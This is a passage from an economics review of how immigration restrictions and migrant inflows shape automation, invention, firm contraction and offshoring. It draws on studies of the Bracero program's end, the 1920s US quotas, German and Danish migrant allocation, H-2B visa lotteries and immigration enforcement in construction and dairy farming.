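Cotton and potatoes accounted for 57% of all the patents before 1965, and patents for these crops then fell by more than half. Cotton patents may have fallen because machines already harvested most of the crop, which left inventors less to do. If so, patents for cotton harvesters would have fallen even if the Bracero program had continued, and using cotton for comparison exaggerates the effect of ending the program on patents for the other crops.

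Without cotton and potatoes, patents for the least exposed crops rose by 50%, about half as much as for the most exposed. Including grapes narrows the gap, because foreign workers did only 3% of the seasonal work on them, but patents for harvesting them rose from 13 in the first period to 124 in the second. Without grapes as well, patents for the least exposed crops rose by only 15%. The direction of San's result is the same in each case, but 16 crops are too few to establish its size.

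The estimate also varies across San's own checks. Adding ten field crops, such as wheat and corn, lowered it from 3.3% to 2.8%. A method based on percentage changes, which drops years with no patents, gave 1.5%.

### Harvesting compared with other farm work

Acemoglu's theorem implies that scarcity should encourage inventions that replace workers more than inventions that make them more useful. The two kinds are hard to tell apart from a patent's text. San cites a 1973 patent for a grape harvester. The machine plainly replaces pickers, but the patent never uses words such as "labor", "work" or "replace".

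San instead used a state report on how many hours California farmers spent on each task for each crop. San reasoned that inventors are more likely to look for ways to replace workers on tasks that take many hours. Harvesting took 50% of the hours on an average crop, cultivating 26% and working the soil about 15%.

| Type of patent | Effect of one more percentage point of foreign labor | Margin of error |
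|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | +3.1% | +2.3% to +4.0% |
| Cultivating | +0.9% | −0.1% to +1.8% |
| Soil working | −0.5% | −2.0% to +0.9% |

Patents therefore rose most in the kind of work that braceros mainly did. San also compared tasks within the same crop and year, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all inventions for that crop, such as a boom in demand for tomatoes. This comparison wouldn't remove the effect of a slowdown in harvesting machines alone, as may have happened with cotton.

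The patents may also help explain why wages didn't rise, since San suggests that new technology weakened the effect of the shortage on pay. That could apply to later years, but a machine patented in 1967 can't have held wages down in 1965. In the first seasons, pay must have stayed flat because farmers adopted existing machines and cut production.

The increase in patents that San found may have outlasted the labor shortage. Illegal migration from Mexico grew quickly in the early 1970s, and many of the new arrivals could do the work braceros had done. If labor became easier to find, inventors should have had less reason to develop harvesters, but patents for the more exposed crops remained high. Inventors may have been building on machines from the late 1960s, as Hémous and colleagues found when they simulated machinery patents. Other changes that favored the same crops could also explain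 this.

A patent also doesn't guarantee a machine that farmers can use. Harvesting patents rose from 9 before 1965 to 16 afterward for lettuce, and from 8 to 12 for celery. Yet both crops had large, lasting falls in output in the states that had relied on braceros. The new inventions came too late or worked too poorly to prevent these losses.

### What happened to the value of farms

Some economists have argued that a labor shortage can benefit farmers in the long run by forcing them to adopt better methods that they had overlooked or that become cheaper as more farms use them. San tested this with the price of farmland, which reflects the profit buyers expect to earn from it. San used the agricultural censuses from 1950 to 1982 to compare counties that grew many of the crops braceros had worked on with counties that grew few of them.

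After the program ended, land values in the more exposed counties fell relative to the others and had not recovered by 1982. San found no such fall in counties that grew the same crops in states that had not employed braceros, which suggests that the loss of workers caused it rather than falling demand for those crops.

The machines reduced the owners' losses, but the owners would have been better off keeping the braceros. Their opposition to ending the program suggests that they expected this. The result fits Caplan's view that replacing willing workers with machines isn't necessarily a gain. But land prices in the affected counties don't reflect benefits to others, such as growers elsewhere who bought the new harvesters or shoppers who paid less for canned tomatoes. San didn't measure these benefits and says they could have outweighed the owners' losses.

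American farm workers, whom the policy was supposed to help, got no measurable increase in pay. The Mexican workers lost legal access to these jobs, and neither study estimates how much this harmed them.

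## The 1920s quotas, the 1973 recruitment stop and local inflows of migrants

The end of the Bracero program mainly affected farms, and other employers may respond differently to losing foreign workers. Congress's 1920s quotas on European immigrants affected cities and mines as well as farms. Researchers have also studied whether firms automate more slowly where migrants arrive.

### How the quotas worked

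In the early twentieth century, close to a million immigrants a year came to the United States, and few rules kept Europeans out. The Emergency Quota Act of 1921 limited European immigration to 360,000 people a year, less than half the yearly number in the early 1910s. Each country's quota was 3% of the people born there who were living in the United States in 1910. In 1924 Congress lowered the figure to 2% and moved the reference year back to 1890, when few southern and eastern Europeans had yet arrived. Their share of all immigrants fell from 70% in the 1910s to 15% after 1924. Congress set no quotas for the Western Hemisphere, including Mexico and Canada, and four times as many people came from there in the 1920s as in the 1900s.

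Because the quotas treated countries so differently, they also affected some American towns far more than others. New migrants tend to settle near people from their own country. If immigrants made up a fifth of the population in two towns, but were all Italian in one and all German in the other, the Italian town would lose far more of its expected arrivals.

Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*, applied this idea to 460 local labor markets. They measured each area's exposure to the quotas by the share of its residents in 1900 who came from restricted countries, giving more weight to countries whose expected migration the quotas cut more. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare the 1920s with the 1900s, leaving out the 1910s because the First World War had interrupted migration. They controlled for the total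 share of immigrants in 1900, so the results depend on where an area's immigrants came from, not how many it had.

Delayed responses to earlier inflows are also less of a problem in the quota period than in modern US data. The correlation between places' immigrant shares over time was only 0.64 around the quotas, compared with more than 0.96 for 1980 to 2010. Abramitzky and colleagues reran the analysis as if Congress had closed the border around 1900 and found no sign that exposed urban or mining areas were already losing immigrants.

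### Cities found other workers

In urban areas, each additional percentage point of exposure reduced the number of European men who arrived over the decade by 1.5 per 100 working-age men already there, but increased the number of men from other groups who moved in by about 2.6 per 100. About a quarter of these other men came from the Western Hemisphere, and most of the rest were white Americans, many of whom settled in the suburbs. The margin of error for the 2.6 runs from 0.1 to 5.1, so the newcomers may have replaced only part of the loss or much more than all of it. In manufacturing, they replaced the lost Europeans nearly one for one.

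The factories therefore had little lasting shortage to respond to, and machine power per factory worker did not measurably change. That estimate is imprecise, however, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 4% for each point of exposure. Factory wages rose by about 1% per point, but the margin of error also includes zero.

The economist Harry Jerome reached a similar conclusion at the time. After examining several hundred plants, he told the American Economic Association in 1927 that he couldn't say with certainty that restriction had caused any marked change in manufacturing. He said mechanical improvements had begun during the boom after the war.

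If a steel mill in Pittsburgh replaces an immigrant with a young man from a farm in Ohio, the farmer has lost a worker because of the quotas, but a comparison of areas counts the farm as barely affected. The comparison could then miss any machine that the farmer buys. To test whether such indirect effects distorted their results for the incomes of US-born workers, Abramitzky and colleagues left out the areas that had sent the most people to heavily exposed places. They still found that exposure to the quotas neither raised nor lowered those incomes. Their income measure depended mainly on a man's occupation, age and state, though, so it would miss a raise for a man who stayed in the same job.

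### Farms grew more wheat and mines shrank

Few replacements came to rural areas. For each point of exposure, the number of newly arrived Europeans fell by about 0.7 per 100 working-age men, and the number of other people seems to have fallen too, though that estimate is very imprecise. Farmers planted more wheat, which took less labor and more machinery than corn or hay. Each point of exposure raised wheat's share of cropland by about 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 1.6 points. Spending on wages per farm worker fell by about 3.5%.

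Part of this change came from farmers changing what they produced rather than automating. The agricultural census started counting tractors only in 1925, after the quotas began, so Abramitzky and colleagues couldn't compare tractor numbers before and after and looked at horses and mules instead. In the late 1920s, rural areas gained about eight tractors for every 100 draft animals they gave up. If farmers in exposed areas had bought many more tractors, they would probably have kept fewer animals, but the number of animals per worker did not measurably change. That estimate is too imprecise to settle whether they bought many more tractors, especially since the number of workers also fell.

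Mining relied more on immigrants, who made up 41% of its workers in 1900, compared with 12% in agriculture. In 1920, workers still did much of the drilling, blasting and loading by hand, and mine owners had few suitable machines to buy until the 1940s. Areas with mines lost immigrant miners, and nobody replaced them. State figures suggest that for each point of exposure, the number of mines fell by about 3% and capital spending per remaining miner fell by about 7%. With only 44 states to compare, neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect. But if labor scarcity had led mine owners to mechanize, capital spending per miner should have risen.

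Mining mechanized quickly after 1939. Capital spending per production worker in mining and similar operations rose by 24% between 1919 and 1939, then by about 800% by 1954. If the quotas encouraged anyone to invent mining machinery, mines took about two decades to adopt it widely.

### Why tractors spread in the 1920s

The gasoline tractor had just become practical when the quotas began, which may explain why farmers could respond in a way that mine owners could not. According to Abramitzky and colleagues, a 2018 study by Byron Lew and Bruce Cater showed that slower immigration hastened mechanization on American farms. It examined tractors on the Northern Great Plains, which was among the areas of the country most exposed to the quotas.

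Lower prices also encouraged farmers to buy tractors. According to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, Henry Ford cut the price of the small Fordson tractor from $625 to $395 in 1922, International Harvester matched the price, and the two companies' sales boomed for the rest of the decade. If the purchase price made up half of a tractor's yearly cost, the formula for the break-even wage implies that the cut lowered that wage by about 18%. Without the cut, wages would have had to rise by about 23% to make a tractor equally attractive. Ford's price was the same for everyone, so it can't easily explain why farmers in one area would mechanize more than farmers in another, but it probably explains much of the national increase.

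Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, calculated that tractors would have been cheaper than horses for nearly twice as many Corn Belt farmers as bought them in the 1920s, and blames financial barriers for the gap. During the Great Depression, the share of Corn Belt farmers who owned a tractor rose from 25% to 40%, and Clarke credits two New Deal agencies with making farmers more willing to invest. Labor was plentiful in the 1930s, so scarcity is a poor explanation for that rise.

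The quotas may even have slowed invention overall. Abramitzky and colleagues cite two studies that found the quotas reduced scientific discovery and patentable ideas. One of them, by Kirk Doran and Chungeun Yoon, found that arrivals of low-skilled workers raised the overall rate of innovation. This is compatible with San's finding that patents for harvesting machines rose after the Bracero program ended. Inventors can file more patents for machines that replace workers but fewer in total, for example because a smaller population buys fewer new products.

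### The recruitment stop of 1973

West Germany stopped recruiting guest workers in November 1973, and some of its neighbors, including Denmark and France, did the same within about a year. People often shorten the story Krikorian recalls, of West German guest workers and Japanese robots, to the quip that Japan got robots while Germany got Turks. If the quip is right, German firms should have automated faster once recruitment ended.

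That is hard to test because the oil crisis had begun a month before the stop, so demand for workers fell at the same time as the supply of new ones. Researchers could compare industries that employed many guest workers with industries that employed few, but car makers were among the largest employers of them, and the oil crisis also hurt car sales. The stop also reduced the foreign population less than one might expect, because a Turkish worker who went home could no longer count on coming back, so many workers stayed and sent for their families.

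The comparison with Japan is also weak. Most guest workers arrived before 1973, at a time when factories everywhere had few robots to buy. Japanese firms installed robots in large numbers only after West Germany had stopped recruiting too. The two countries now have similar numbers of industrial robots per factory worker. Guest workers may have delayed automation in particular German plants, but comparing the two countries can't show this because their industries, unions and machine makers also differed.

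A later German policy, under which the government decided where a large group of immigrants would live, provides a much better test. In *Labor supply and automation innovation*, Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024) studied what happened to patents under this policy.

### Germany assigns immigrants to regions

After the fall of the Iron Curtain, about 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved from Eastern Europe to Germany between 1990 and 2006. They equaled about 6.7% of the country's workforce. They became citizens on arrival and could work immediately, but employers often didn't recognize their qualifications. About 43% worked in low-skilled jobs, compared with 2% of natives.

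At first, the newcomers chose where to live. Many settled near the national reception center in Friedland or in areas with factory jobs, and in some municipalities they made up a fifth of the population or more. To spread them more evenly, most West German states began assigning them to counties in 1996. Lower Saxony followed in 1997 and Hesse in 2002. Officials divided newcomers among a state's counties mainly by population and area, without considering whether local employers needed workers. Anyone who moved away within three years lost welfare benefits, so few did.

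Danzer and colleagues followed 127 labor market regions, with an average population of about 370,000, from 1991 to 2006. They counted applications to the European Patent Office by inventors in each region and trained software to recognize automation patents from their text. They compared regions that received many ethnic Germans, relative to their existing low-skilled workforce, with regions that received few.

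A 10% increase in the low-skilled workforce reduced automation's share of a region's patents by about 3.3 percentage points. In an average region, inventors filed about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year, while the number of other patents hardly changed. The effect was largest in the fourth year after the policy began and then faded.

The effect of extra workers on automation patents was strongest among large manufacturers, and mainly involved patents for production processes, not for products. This suggests that these companies were developing machines and methods for their own factories. The effect appeared only in regions where employers had trouble finding workers.

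The effect doesn't seem to have come mainly through wages. German labor rules and union agreements limit how far pay can fall, and the newcomers mostly increased employment. A manufacturer that had been unable to staff its night shift could now do so at the usual wage, so it had less reason to develop a machine for the job. While Hémous and colleagues found that patents respond to wages, the German result suggests that scarcity can also matter when pay doesn't change.

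### What allocation solves that a shift-share design doesn't

A shift-share design could give misleading results for the German newcomers. Many of them chose to live near factory jobs in the early 1990s, so using their choices to predict later arrivals would produce large predicted inflows in manufacturing regions, where firms file many automation patents for reasons unrelated to immigration.

When officials assign people by population and area, a booming region can't attract more than its quota, and migrants can't avoid a region where machines are replacing workers. Where earlier migrants settled also matters much less. Allocation therefore keeps migrants' choices out of the comparison, at least for the three years in which moving is costly.

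Allocating migrants by quota doesn't remove every other difference between regions. Because the quotas partly depended on area, sparsely populated counties received more newcomers per worker. If automation was already growing more slowly in those counties, researchers could mistake that trend for an effect of the newcomers. An even distribution also leaves smaller differences in inflows between regions to study. And researchers can't measure how a change in migration affects the whole country by comparing one region with another.

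### Robots and migrants in Denmark

From 1986 to 1998, Denmark also assigned refugees to municipalities without regard to their skills, their wishes or local economic conditions. *Automation and Low-Skill Labor* (Mann and Pozzoli, 2022) uses this policy to study whether firms buy fewer robots where more migrants work.

Mann and Pozzoli focused on migrants from outside Western countries, who rose from about 1.5% of the workforce in 1995 to almost 8% in 2019. Compared with Danish workers, these migrants earned less per hour and were more likely to have left school early and to do routine work, which robots can often do. The study predicted each municipality's migrant share from where people of each nationality lived in 1993, rather than using the actual number of migrants. This is a shift-share design, but officials had partly created the 1993 settlement pattern it starts from.

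Only some of the immigrants in this design were allocated to municipalities. Refugees made up about 30% of the relevant immigrants in 1993, so most of the others had presumably chosen where to live. Many of the later arrivals came from Eastern Europe after the European Union expanded, and they could settle where they liked. Mann and Pozzoli checked that municipalities with larger predicted inflows had not already been buying fewer robots between 1993 and 1995.

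Denmark imports most of its robots, so customs records show which firms bought them. The study covered about 3,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 97 municipalities. In a typical year, about 42 of every 1,000 firms imported a robot. When migrants' share of a municipality's workforce rose by one percentage point, that number fell 7%, to about 39, with a margin of error of one to five fewer firms per 1,000. Firms that did import robots spent about 15% less on them, although the evidence for this effect is borderline.

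Migration had less effect on whether firms bought their first robot than on whether firms bought robots in general, so much of the effect came from existing users, who added fewer robots than they otherwise would have. Firms' total capital, which includes buildings and ordinary equipment, did not change measurably. This supports the idea that migrants do work that robots could do, since a general fall in investment would have affected other capital too.

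Mann and Pozzoli's main definition of robots includes a customs category for miscellaneous machines, because industrial robots alone did not match published figures on robot shipments. The effect was smaller but still present when they counted only industrial robots. They also recorded each firm's location as its headquarters, although 95% of the firms had more than one site. If a company based in Copenhagen installed robots in a Jutland factory, they would link that decision to the number of migrants in Copenhagen.

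The Danish evidence is that firms bought somewhat fewer robots than they would have without more migrants. National totals would give the opposite impression, because the share of firms in the study that used robots rose from at least 6% to 20% while migrants' share of the workforce grew about fivefold. Over the same period, robots became better and cheaper, and demand for them grew everywhere.

Ethan Lewis, who also worked on the Bracero study, found a similar pattern in surveys of American manufacturers from the early 1990s. As Abramitzky and colleagues summarize his 2011 paper, areas that received more low-skilled workers were slower to adopt numerically controlled machines, which follow programmed instructions, and other kinds of factory automation. The paper's title refers to capital-skill complementarity, the idea that machines raise demand for skilled workers compared with unskilled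 ones. If so, an area with many unskilled workers gains less from such machines. Ferrie found the opposite pattern for the 1840s and 1850s, so the effect of migrants depends on the technology of the time.

### When robots keep migrants away

Migrants may avoid places where robots have taken the jobs they would have done, so an area with many migrants and few robots doesn't prove that migrants discourage firms from buying robots. Chopra and Mukherji (2025), in *Automation and Local Labour Markets*, measured how migrants responded to robots in the United States between 1990 and 2015.

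They estimated how many robots each area was likely to receive, based on its industries in 1970 and the later spread of robots in those industries in five European countries. For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, population growth was 5.5 percentage points lower among low-skilled immigrants and 1.0 point lower among low-skilled natives. In an area with 100,000 workers and 10,000 low-skilled immigrants of working age, adding 100 robots would leave about 550 fewer of these immigrants than the area otherwise would have had, or more than five per robot.

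Fewer immigrants moved to these areas from elsewhere in the United States, and more of those already there left. The robots had no clear effect on arrivals from abroad. The immigrants who moved had mostly lived in the country for more than a decade and presumably knew where else they could find work.

This response could make a simple comparison of towns exaggerate how far migrants discourage automation, but in Mann and Pozzoli's data the bias seems to run the other way. Their simple comparison suggests that an extra percentage point of migrants reduces the probability of importing a robot by 5%, and their shift-share estimate is 7%. If robots had mainly been driving migrants away, the simple comparison should have shown the larger effect. The more important problem in Denmark may have been that successful local economies both attracted migrants and had firms that could afford robots. The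 two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Causation in both directions could also produce a loop in which robots lead immigrants to leave an area, the remaining employers find it harder to hire, and some of them then buy robots too. Chopra and Mukherji found a small sign that hiring gets harder. In areas with a median share of low-skilled immigrants, robots reduced natives' wages by 0.07 percentage points less than in areas with a share at the lowest quartile. An effect that small would rarely change a firm's decision about a robot.

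### How large the effects are

The studies measure different things, so their effects are hard to compare directly.

| Change in workers | Response |
|---|---|
| US cities, 1920s: one more point of exposure to the quotas | Other workers moved in; machine power per factory worker changed by −4% to +4% |
| US farm areas, 1920s: one more point of exposure | Wheat's share of cropland rose by 0.8 points |
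| US mines, 1920s: one more point of exposure | Capital spending per miner fell by about 7%, but possibly not at all |
| US harvests after 1964: ten more points of a crop's seasonal labor foreign | About 39% more harvesting patents a year |
| Danish municipalities, 1995–2019: one more point of the workforce from non-Western countries | 7% fewer firms imported a robot each year |
| German regions, 1991–2006: 10% more low-skilled workers | 2.5 fewer automation patents a year |

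The Danish and German results can be compared by expressing both as changes in the number of low-skilled workers. About 22% of Danish native workers had not completed secondary school. If every additional migrant did low-skilled work, an inflow equal to 1% of all workers would increase the low-skilled workforce by about 4.5%. The German estimate implies that an increase of that size would reduce automation patents in an average region by about one a year. Both effects are noticeable, but most robot purchases and automation patents would still occur after an inflow of this size.

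Patenting seems to have responded much more to the end of the Bracero program than to migrant inflows in Germany. In an average German region, 10% more low-skilled workers reduced automation patents by 2.5, which is 3.3% of the region's roughly 75 patents. If a third of those 75 were for automation, automation patents fell by about a tenth. San's result implies a change about four times as large when growers lose a tenth of a crop's seasonal labor. Part of the gap probably comes from how the studies counted patents. San counted all US patents for a crop, wherever the inventor lived. Danzer and colleagues counted patents by inventors within a region, but a German machine maker that sells across Europe has little reason to change its plans because one region received more workers. Their method therefore mainly detects companies that invent for their own factories.

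San's estimate also depends heavily on a few crops, as the results without cotton and grapes showed. The true gap could be much smaller.

### Whether closing a border is the reverse of opening one

In the simplest theory, losing 1,000 workers increases automation by as much as gaining 1,000 reduces it. If so, when a Danish municipality lost migrants equal to 1% of its workforce, about 45 in every 1,000 firms would import a robot each year, up from 42. But there are several reasons to expect firms to respond differently to losing workers than to gaining them.

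Because machines last, firms that buy them when labor is scarce rarely scrap them when it becomes plentiful. In Cabrera's budget for a dairy that expects no extra milk, a farmer should buy robots if labor costs more than $23 an hour. Once bought, the robots cost only about $6 to run for each hour of labor they save, so the farmer would return to hand milking only if labor cost less than that, ignoring what the used robots would sell for. If a restriction raised labor costs from $20 to $24 and the government later lifted it, the dairy would keep its robots.

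Opening a border therefore affects new purchases first. The International Federation of Robotics assumes that a robot lasts 12 years, so a steady 7% fall in purchases takes about 12 years to reduce the number of robots in use by 7%. Closing a border could change the number in use much faster. If firms suddenly wanted 7% more robots and normally replaced a twelfth of them each year, they would need extra robots equal to about 84% of a normal year's purchases. But manufacturers would need time to supply them, and employers who expected the restriction to end would wait to buy.

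When immigration to an area rises or falls, other workers' moves partly offset the change, so the number of workers available to firms changes by less than the number of immigrants. American cities that lost European immigrants attracted Americans, Mexicans and Canadians. Research cited by Abramitzky and colleagues found that fewer people moved to German border areas from the rest of Germany when Czech workers arrived there. In the 1920s, American employers could still hire from Mexico and Canada, but a government can close its borders to immigrants from every country at once, as the United States nearly did in 2025.

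Restricting immigration also has effects that depend more on which machines exist than the effects of an inflow do. A firm can always respond to an inflow by hiring migrants instead of buying its next robot, but it can replace migrants who leave only if someone sells a machine that does the work, as mine owners learned in the 1920s. The German and Danish results come mostly from factories and other large firms, where robots were already available, so they are weak evidence of how a building contractor or a nursing home would respond to losing the same number of workers.

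Inventions may outlast the labor shortages that prompted them. Patents for the crops that had relied on braceros remained high for at least two decades, while the fall in automation patents in the German regions faded after several years. This may be because growers keep a working harvester even when workers become plentiful again, while manufacturers can return to projects they put off during an inflow of workers.

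## When firms shrink, move or change what they make

When employers lose foreign workers, the main alternatives to replacing them with machines are contraction and output-mix adjustment. In contraction, a firm or industry produces less, closes or doesn't expand. In output-mix adjustment, it shifts toward products that need less labor. After the 1920s quotas, for example, farmers planted more wheat and mine owners seem to have closed mines.

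These responses are probably more common than automation. A firm can replace lost workers with machines only if someone sells a suitable machine, it costs less than workers at the new wage, and the firm can still make a profit at a price customers will pay. If any of those conditions fails, the firm produces less. A smaller firm also needs fewer of the machines it already uses. A landscaping company that loses half its crews needs only half as many mowers and trucks. If most firms respond this way, immigration restriction reduces spending on equipment, the opposite of what its supporters expect.

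### More machines per worker without automation

Suppose a country has only flower nurseries and bottling plants. The nurseries employ 600 people with $10,000 of equipment each, and the bottling plants employ 400 people with $100,000 each. Together the 1,000 workers have $46 million of equipment, or $46,000 each. The government then sends 300 nursery workers back to their home countries, half the nurseries close, and their owners sell the equipment abroad. The remaining 700 workers have $43 million of equipment, or about $61,400 each. Equipment per worker has risen by about a third, although the country has less equipment than before and no firm has automated anything.

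Output per worker can also rise because lower-output jobs disappear. If a country has 600 nursery workers who each produce $40,000 a year and 400 bottling workers who each produce $90,000, losing 300 of the nursery workers raises average output from $60,000 to about $68,600, while the country's total output falls from $60 million to $48 million.

So far the example includes only contraction. In an output-mix adjustment, the bottling plants would also expand. If 100 of the remaining nursery workers moved to bottling and the plants bought the usual $100,000 of equipment for each of them, average equipment per worker would reach about $74,300. The plants would have bought more equipment, but filling a case of bottles would take as much labor as before. Economists call this shift between industries the Rybczynski effect.

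Researchers can't use national totals to distinguish these cases from one in which the nurseries bought robots. They need data on individual firms or on how firms make each product. Clemens and Lewis (2022), in *The Effect of Low-Skill Immigration Restrictions on US Firms and Workers*, note that researchers have generally found shifts between firms to be small, and that economies adjust to immigration mostly through changes within firms. But the studies they cite covered places where migrants arrived, and firms may respond differently when migrants leave.

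### A lottery for seasonal workers

Clemens and Lewis, who also worked on the Bracero study, studied a case where chance decided which firms got foreign workers. Landscapers, seafood processors, hotels and other employers outside farming can hire foreigners for seasonal jobs on H-2B visas. Congress caps these visas at 66,000 a year and reserves 33,000 of them for jobs between April and September. For those months in 2022, employers asked for 136,555 workers.

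The Labor Department processes the applications in random order and gives each one a letter. Employers who draw an A can usually hire nearly everyone they asked for, but the government often runs out of visas before it reaches the others. In 2021 and 2022 it released extra visas later, so employers with worse letters could still hire roughly half the workers they wanted.

Clemens and Lewis surveyed 472 firms that had entered the 2021 and 2022 H-2B visa lotteries. They published their hypotheses and methods before receiving any answers. Winning firms employed 86% more H-2B workers than losing firms and also differed in other ways.

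| Outcome | Winning firms compared with losing firms | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14% higher | 4% to 26% higher |
| Spending on equipment and real estate | 3.8 times as high | 1.7 to 8.5 times as high |
| Profit as a share of revenue, change from the year before | 10% more growth | 0% to 21% more |
| US seasonal workers | 12% more | 7% fewer to 35% more |

Firms that lost the visa lottery did not hire more Americans to replace the missing workers. Rural firms that could hire more foreigners also hired more Americans, about 6% more for each 10% increase in foreign workers. Firms without visas "just become smaller firms", Lewis said in the American Economic Association's *Winning the visa lottery* (2026). A traveling carnival, for example, visits fewer cities.

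Losing firms spent far less on equipment than winning firms, though they should have spent more if they had replaced the missing workers with machines. Clemens and Lewis conclude that these firms have little scope to automate.

The revenue figures are consistent with this. H-2B workers' share of revenue is an estimated 11%, so losing almost half of these workers would directly cost a firm about 6% of its revenue. If machines had taken over some of the work, the loss should have been smaller. The actual loss was about 13%, which suggests that losing firms also cut back on other things, although the margin of error includes 6%.

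The evidence on machines has three weaknesses. The survey asked about equipment and real estate together, so a winning firm that bought land and a losing firm that bought a robotic mower would both count as investing. Many firms invest nothing in a given year, and the statistical method Clemens and Lewis used to include them can distort the size of an effect, so the direction of the investment result is more reliable than the figure of 3.8. Most importantly, the survey covers only the season after each lottery. A firm that loses one year may win the next, so it has little reason to buy a machine that takes years to pay off.

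Trade associations of firms that use the visas distributed the survey, and respondents knew whether they had won the lottery, so some losers may have exaggerated the damage. However, the mix of lottery letters among respondents closely matched the mix among all entrants, so losers were not unusually likely to respond.

Winners may also have taken customers from losers, in which case total output would have fallen by less than the comparison suggests. Clemens and Lewis tested this with data from 2020, when losers far outnumbered winners, so each winner had more customers to take. Revenue responded about as much as in the other years, so such switching probably explains little of the effect.

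### Fewer builders and fewer homes

Between 2008 and 2013, a federal program called Secure Communities began sending the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested to immigration authorities. It reached different counties in different years and led to more than 300,000 deportations. Howard, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Cracking Down, Pricing Up*, studied its effect on house building over several years, using a difference-in-differences design to compare counties that had joined with counties that had not joined yet.

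By the third year, an average county of about 500,000 people had lost nearly 1,300 foreign-born construction workers with little education. Americans filled only 21% to 63% of the gap in lower-skilled jobs, such as roofing and carpentry, depending on the year. The number of workers in more skilled trades, such as plumbing and electrical work, fell by about 1,300, and most of those who left were U.S.-born.

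Over four years, builders in the average county took out permits for 2,578 fewer homes than they otherwise would have and completed almost 2,000 fewer, about a year's worth of construction. They also built slightly smaller houses, with fewer bedrooms and bathrooms. By the fourth year, a new home of a given size and type cost about 18% more.

County populations didn't fall, so builders had not simply lost customers. Pay in construction rose by at most 4.6% relative to other pay, mostly because pay elsewhere fell. Flat pay can also mean that employers have switched to machines, as in the Bracero model, but builders who had switched successfully would have kept up their output. Howard and colleagues have no data on machinery. Some builders may have started buying factory-made walls or roof trusses, but too few did to prevent the fall in construction.

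The estimates are less certain because the program coincided with the collapse of the housing market and reached southern border areas first. Howard and colleagues found that neither earlier construction growth nor the size of the previous house-price boom predicted when a county joined, which makes it less likely that the housing crash explains the result. The fourth-year figures, including the 18% rise in prices, depend on a comparison with only 30 counties that had not yet joined.

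### Dairies that automated and still shrank

Unlike builders, dairy farmers could already buy machines for much of the work. Some counties signed 287(g) agreements, which let their police enforce federal immigration rules. In *Can Technology Compensate for a Labor Shortage?*, Charlton and Kostandini (2021) compared dairies in places that introduced these agreements at different times. After an agreement began, dairies were more likely to use certain labor-saving technologies and produced more per unit of labor. But the number of dairies, their average size and the county's total milk production all fell. Charlton and Kostandini conclude that technology did not fully make up for the lost workers, at least in the short run.

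The policy therefore led some farms to automate and shrank the industry as a whole. Part of the efficiency gain may have come from this contraction. If the dairies that used the most labor per cow closed, average efficiency would rise even if no remaining farm changed its methods, as in the nursery example.

In a more recent survey of dairies in the Great Lakes states, farms with a labor shortage were 30% more likely than others to cut milk production, 21% more likely to raise wages and 6% more likely to adopt labor-saving technology, according to Michigan State University's *Dairy farm labor shortages, adaptation strategies and preferences for workforce policy options*. Several farms reported having no cows because they had recently sold their herds.

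The survey can't show that the shortages caused these differences, because a farm in financial trouble may struggle to keep its workers and also cut production. The survey does suggest that even where milking robots are available, farmers short of workers more often respond by producing less milk or raising pay.

### Moving the work abroad

Employers may also move the work abroad. A tighter cap on H-1B visas for specialists took effect in 2004. Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, combined visa records with data on US multinationals' foreign operations. For every visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired 0.9. Most of the hiring was in China, India and Canada, and the jobs most affected involved research and development.

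On a company's American payroll, moving an engineering team from Seattle to Vancouver looks the same as automating its work.

At the average multinational, six in ten refusals did not lead to a new job abroad. Some companies may instead have hired Americans, dropped projects or bought software that did part of the work, but the number of people hired abroad doesn't show how many did each.

### What decides between machines and contraction

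The clearest condition for automation is that a suitable machine is available. When the Bracero program ended, tomato growers had one and lettuce growers did not. Apple growers are now somewhere in between. Charlton (2026), in *Agricultural Robots and H-2A*, a note from Montana State University, describes a project to combine apple-picking robots with a machine that sorts fruit in the orchard. If the project succeeds, growers will need fewer workers, but they will still need a crew to pick the apples the robots miss, so a grower who can find no workers won't be able to harvest the whole crop. Whether the robots are profitable will depend on their speed, how much fruit they bruise and what pickers earn.

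A firm also has to make a profit with the machine, which is harder when customers can buy the product elsewhere. Suppose a grower sells asparagus for $30 a case. Hand picking costs $12 a case and everything else costs $15. A machine would halve the cost of picking but add $7.50 a case, so the grower has no reason to buy it. If wages then rise by 30%, a hand-picked case costs $30.60 and a machine-picked case costs $30.30. The machine is now cheaper, but if imports hold the price at $30, the grower loses money either way and stops growing asparagus. If there were no imports and the price rose to $32, the grower would buy the machine.

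Many growers of hand-picked crops seem to be in this position. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, an article in the farm economics magazine Choices, cites a 2018 study of California which found that harvest labor shortages persist because another picker adds too little to a farm's income to pay for a higher wage. The H-2B lottery provides a more direct test. Losing workers reduced revenue more than twice as much at firms that said competitors could very easily take their customers by charging less.

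Firms protected from imports may still shrink instead of automating. Finished houses can't be imported like asparagus, and new home prices rose sharply under Secure Communities, but builders built fewer homes. Higher prices help firms automate only if suitable machines are available.

Large firms can more easily justify buying a machine, and they also seem to withstand labor shortages better. In the lottery study, losing workers affected small firms' revenue roughly three times as much as large firms'. But large firms may depend more on immigrants. A family can milk a small herd itself, and Choices reports that California's dairies, which are larger than Wisconsin's, rely more on immigrant labor. This may be why the average dairy got smaller after counties introduced 287(g) agreements, even though one would expect the smallest farms to close first.

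Larger firms also have more alternatives to machines. A multinational can expand an office in India, which a start-up usually can't do. Glennon told the US Senate that start-ups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants.

Credit matters because machines pay off slowly. Milking robots take four to seven years to produce a positive cash flow, according to Michigan State University. In the lottery study, access to foreign workers affected investment much more at small firms than at large ones, and at rural firms than at urban ones. Clemens and Lewis take this as a sign that small and rural firms have trouble raising money. None of these studies followed firms' loan applications, so the evidence on credit is indirect.

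Firms' responses also depend on how long they expect a restriction to last, so a yearly lottery can't show how they would respond to a permanent cut in visas. Clemens and Lewis expect a permanent increase in visas to raise investment by more than winning one lottery does. By the same reasoning, a permanent cut could lead some firms to buy machines they wouldn't buy after losing one lottery, and others to close.

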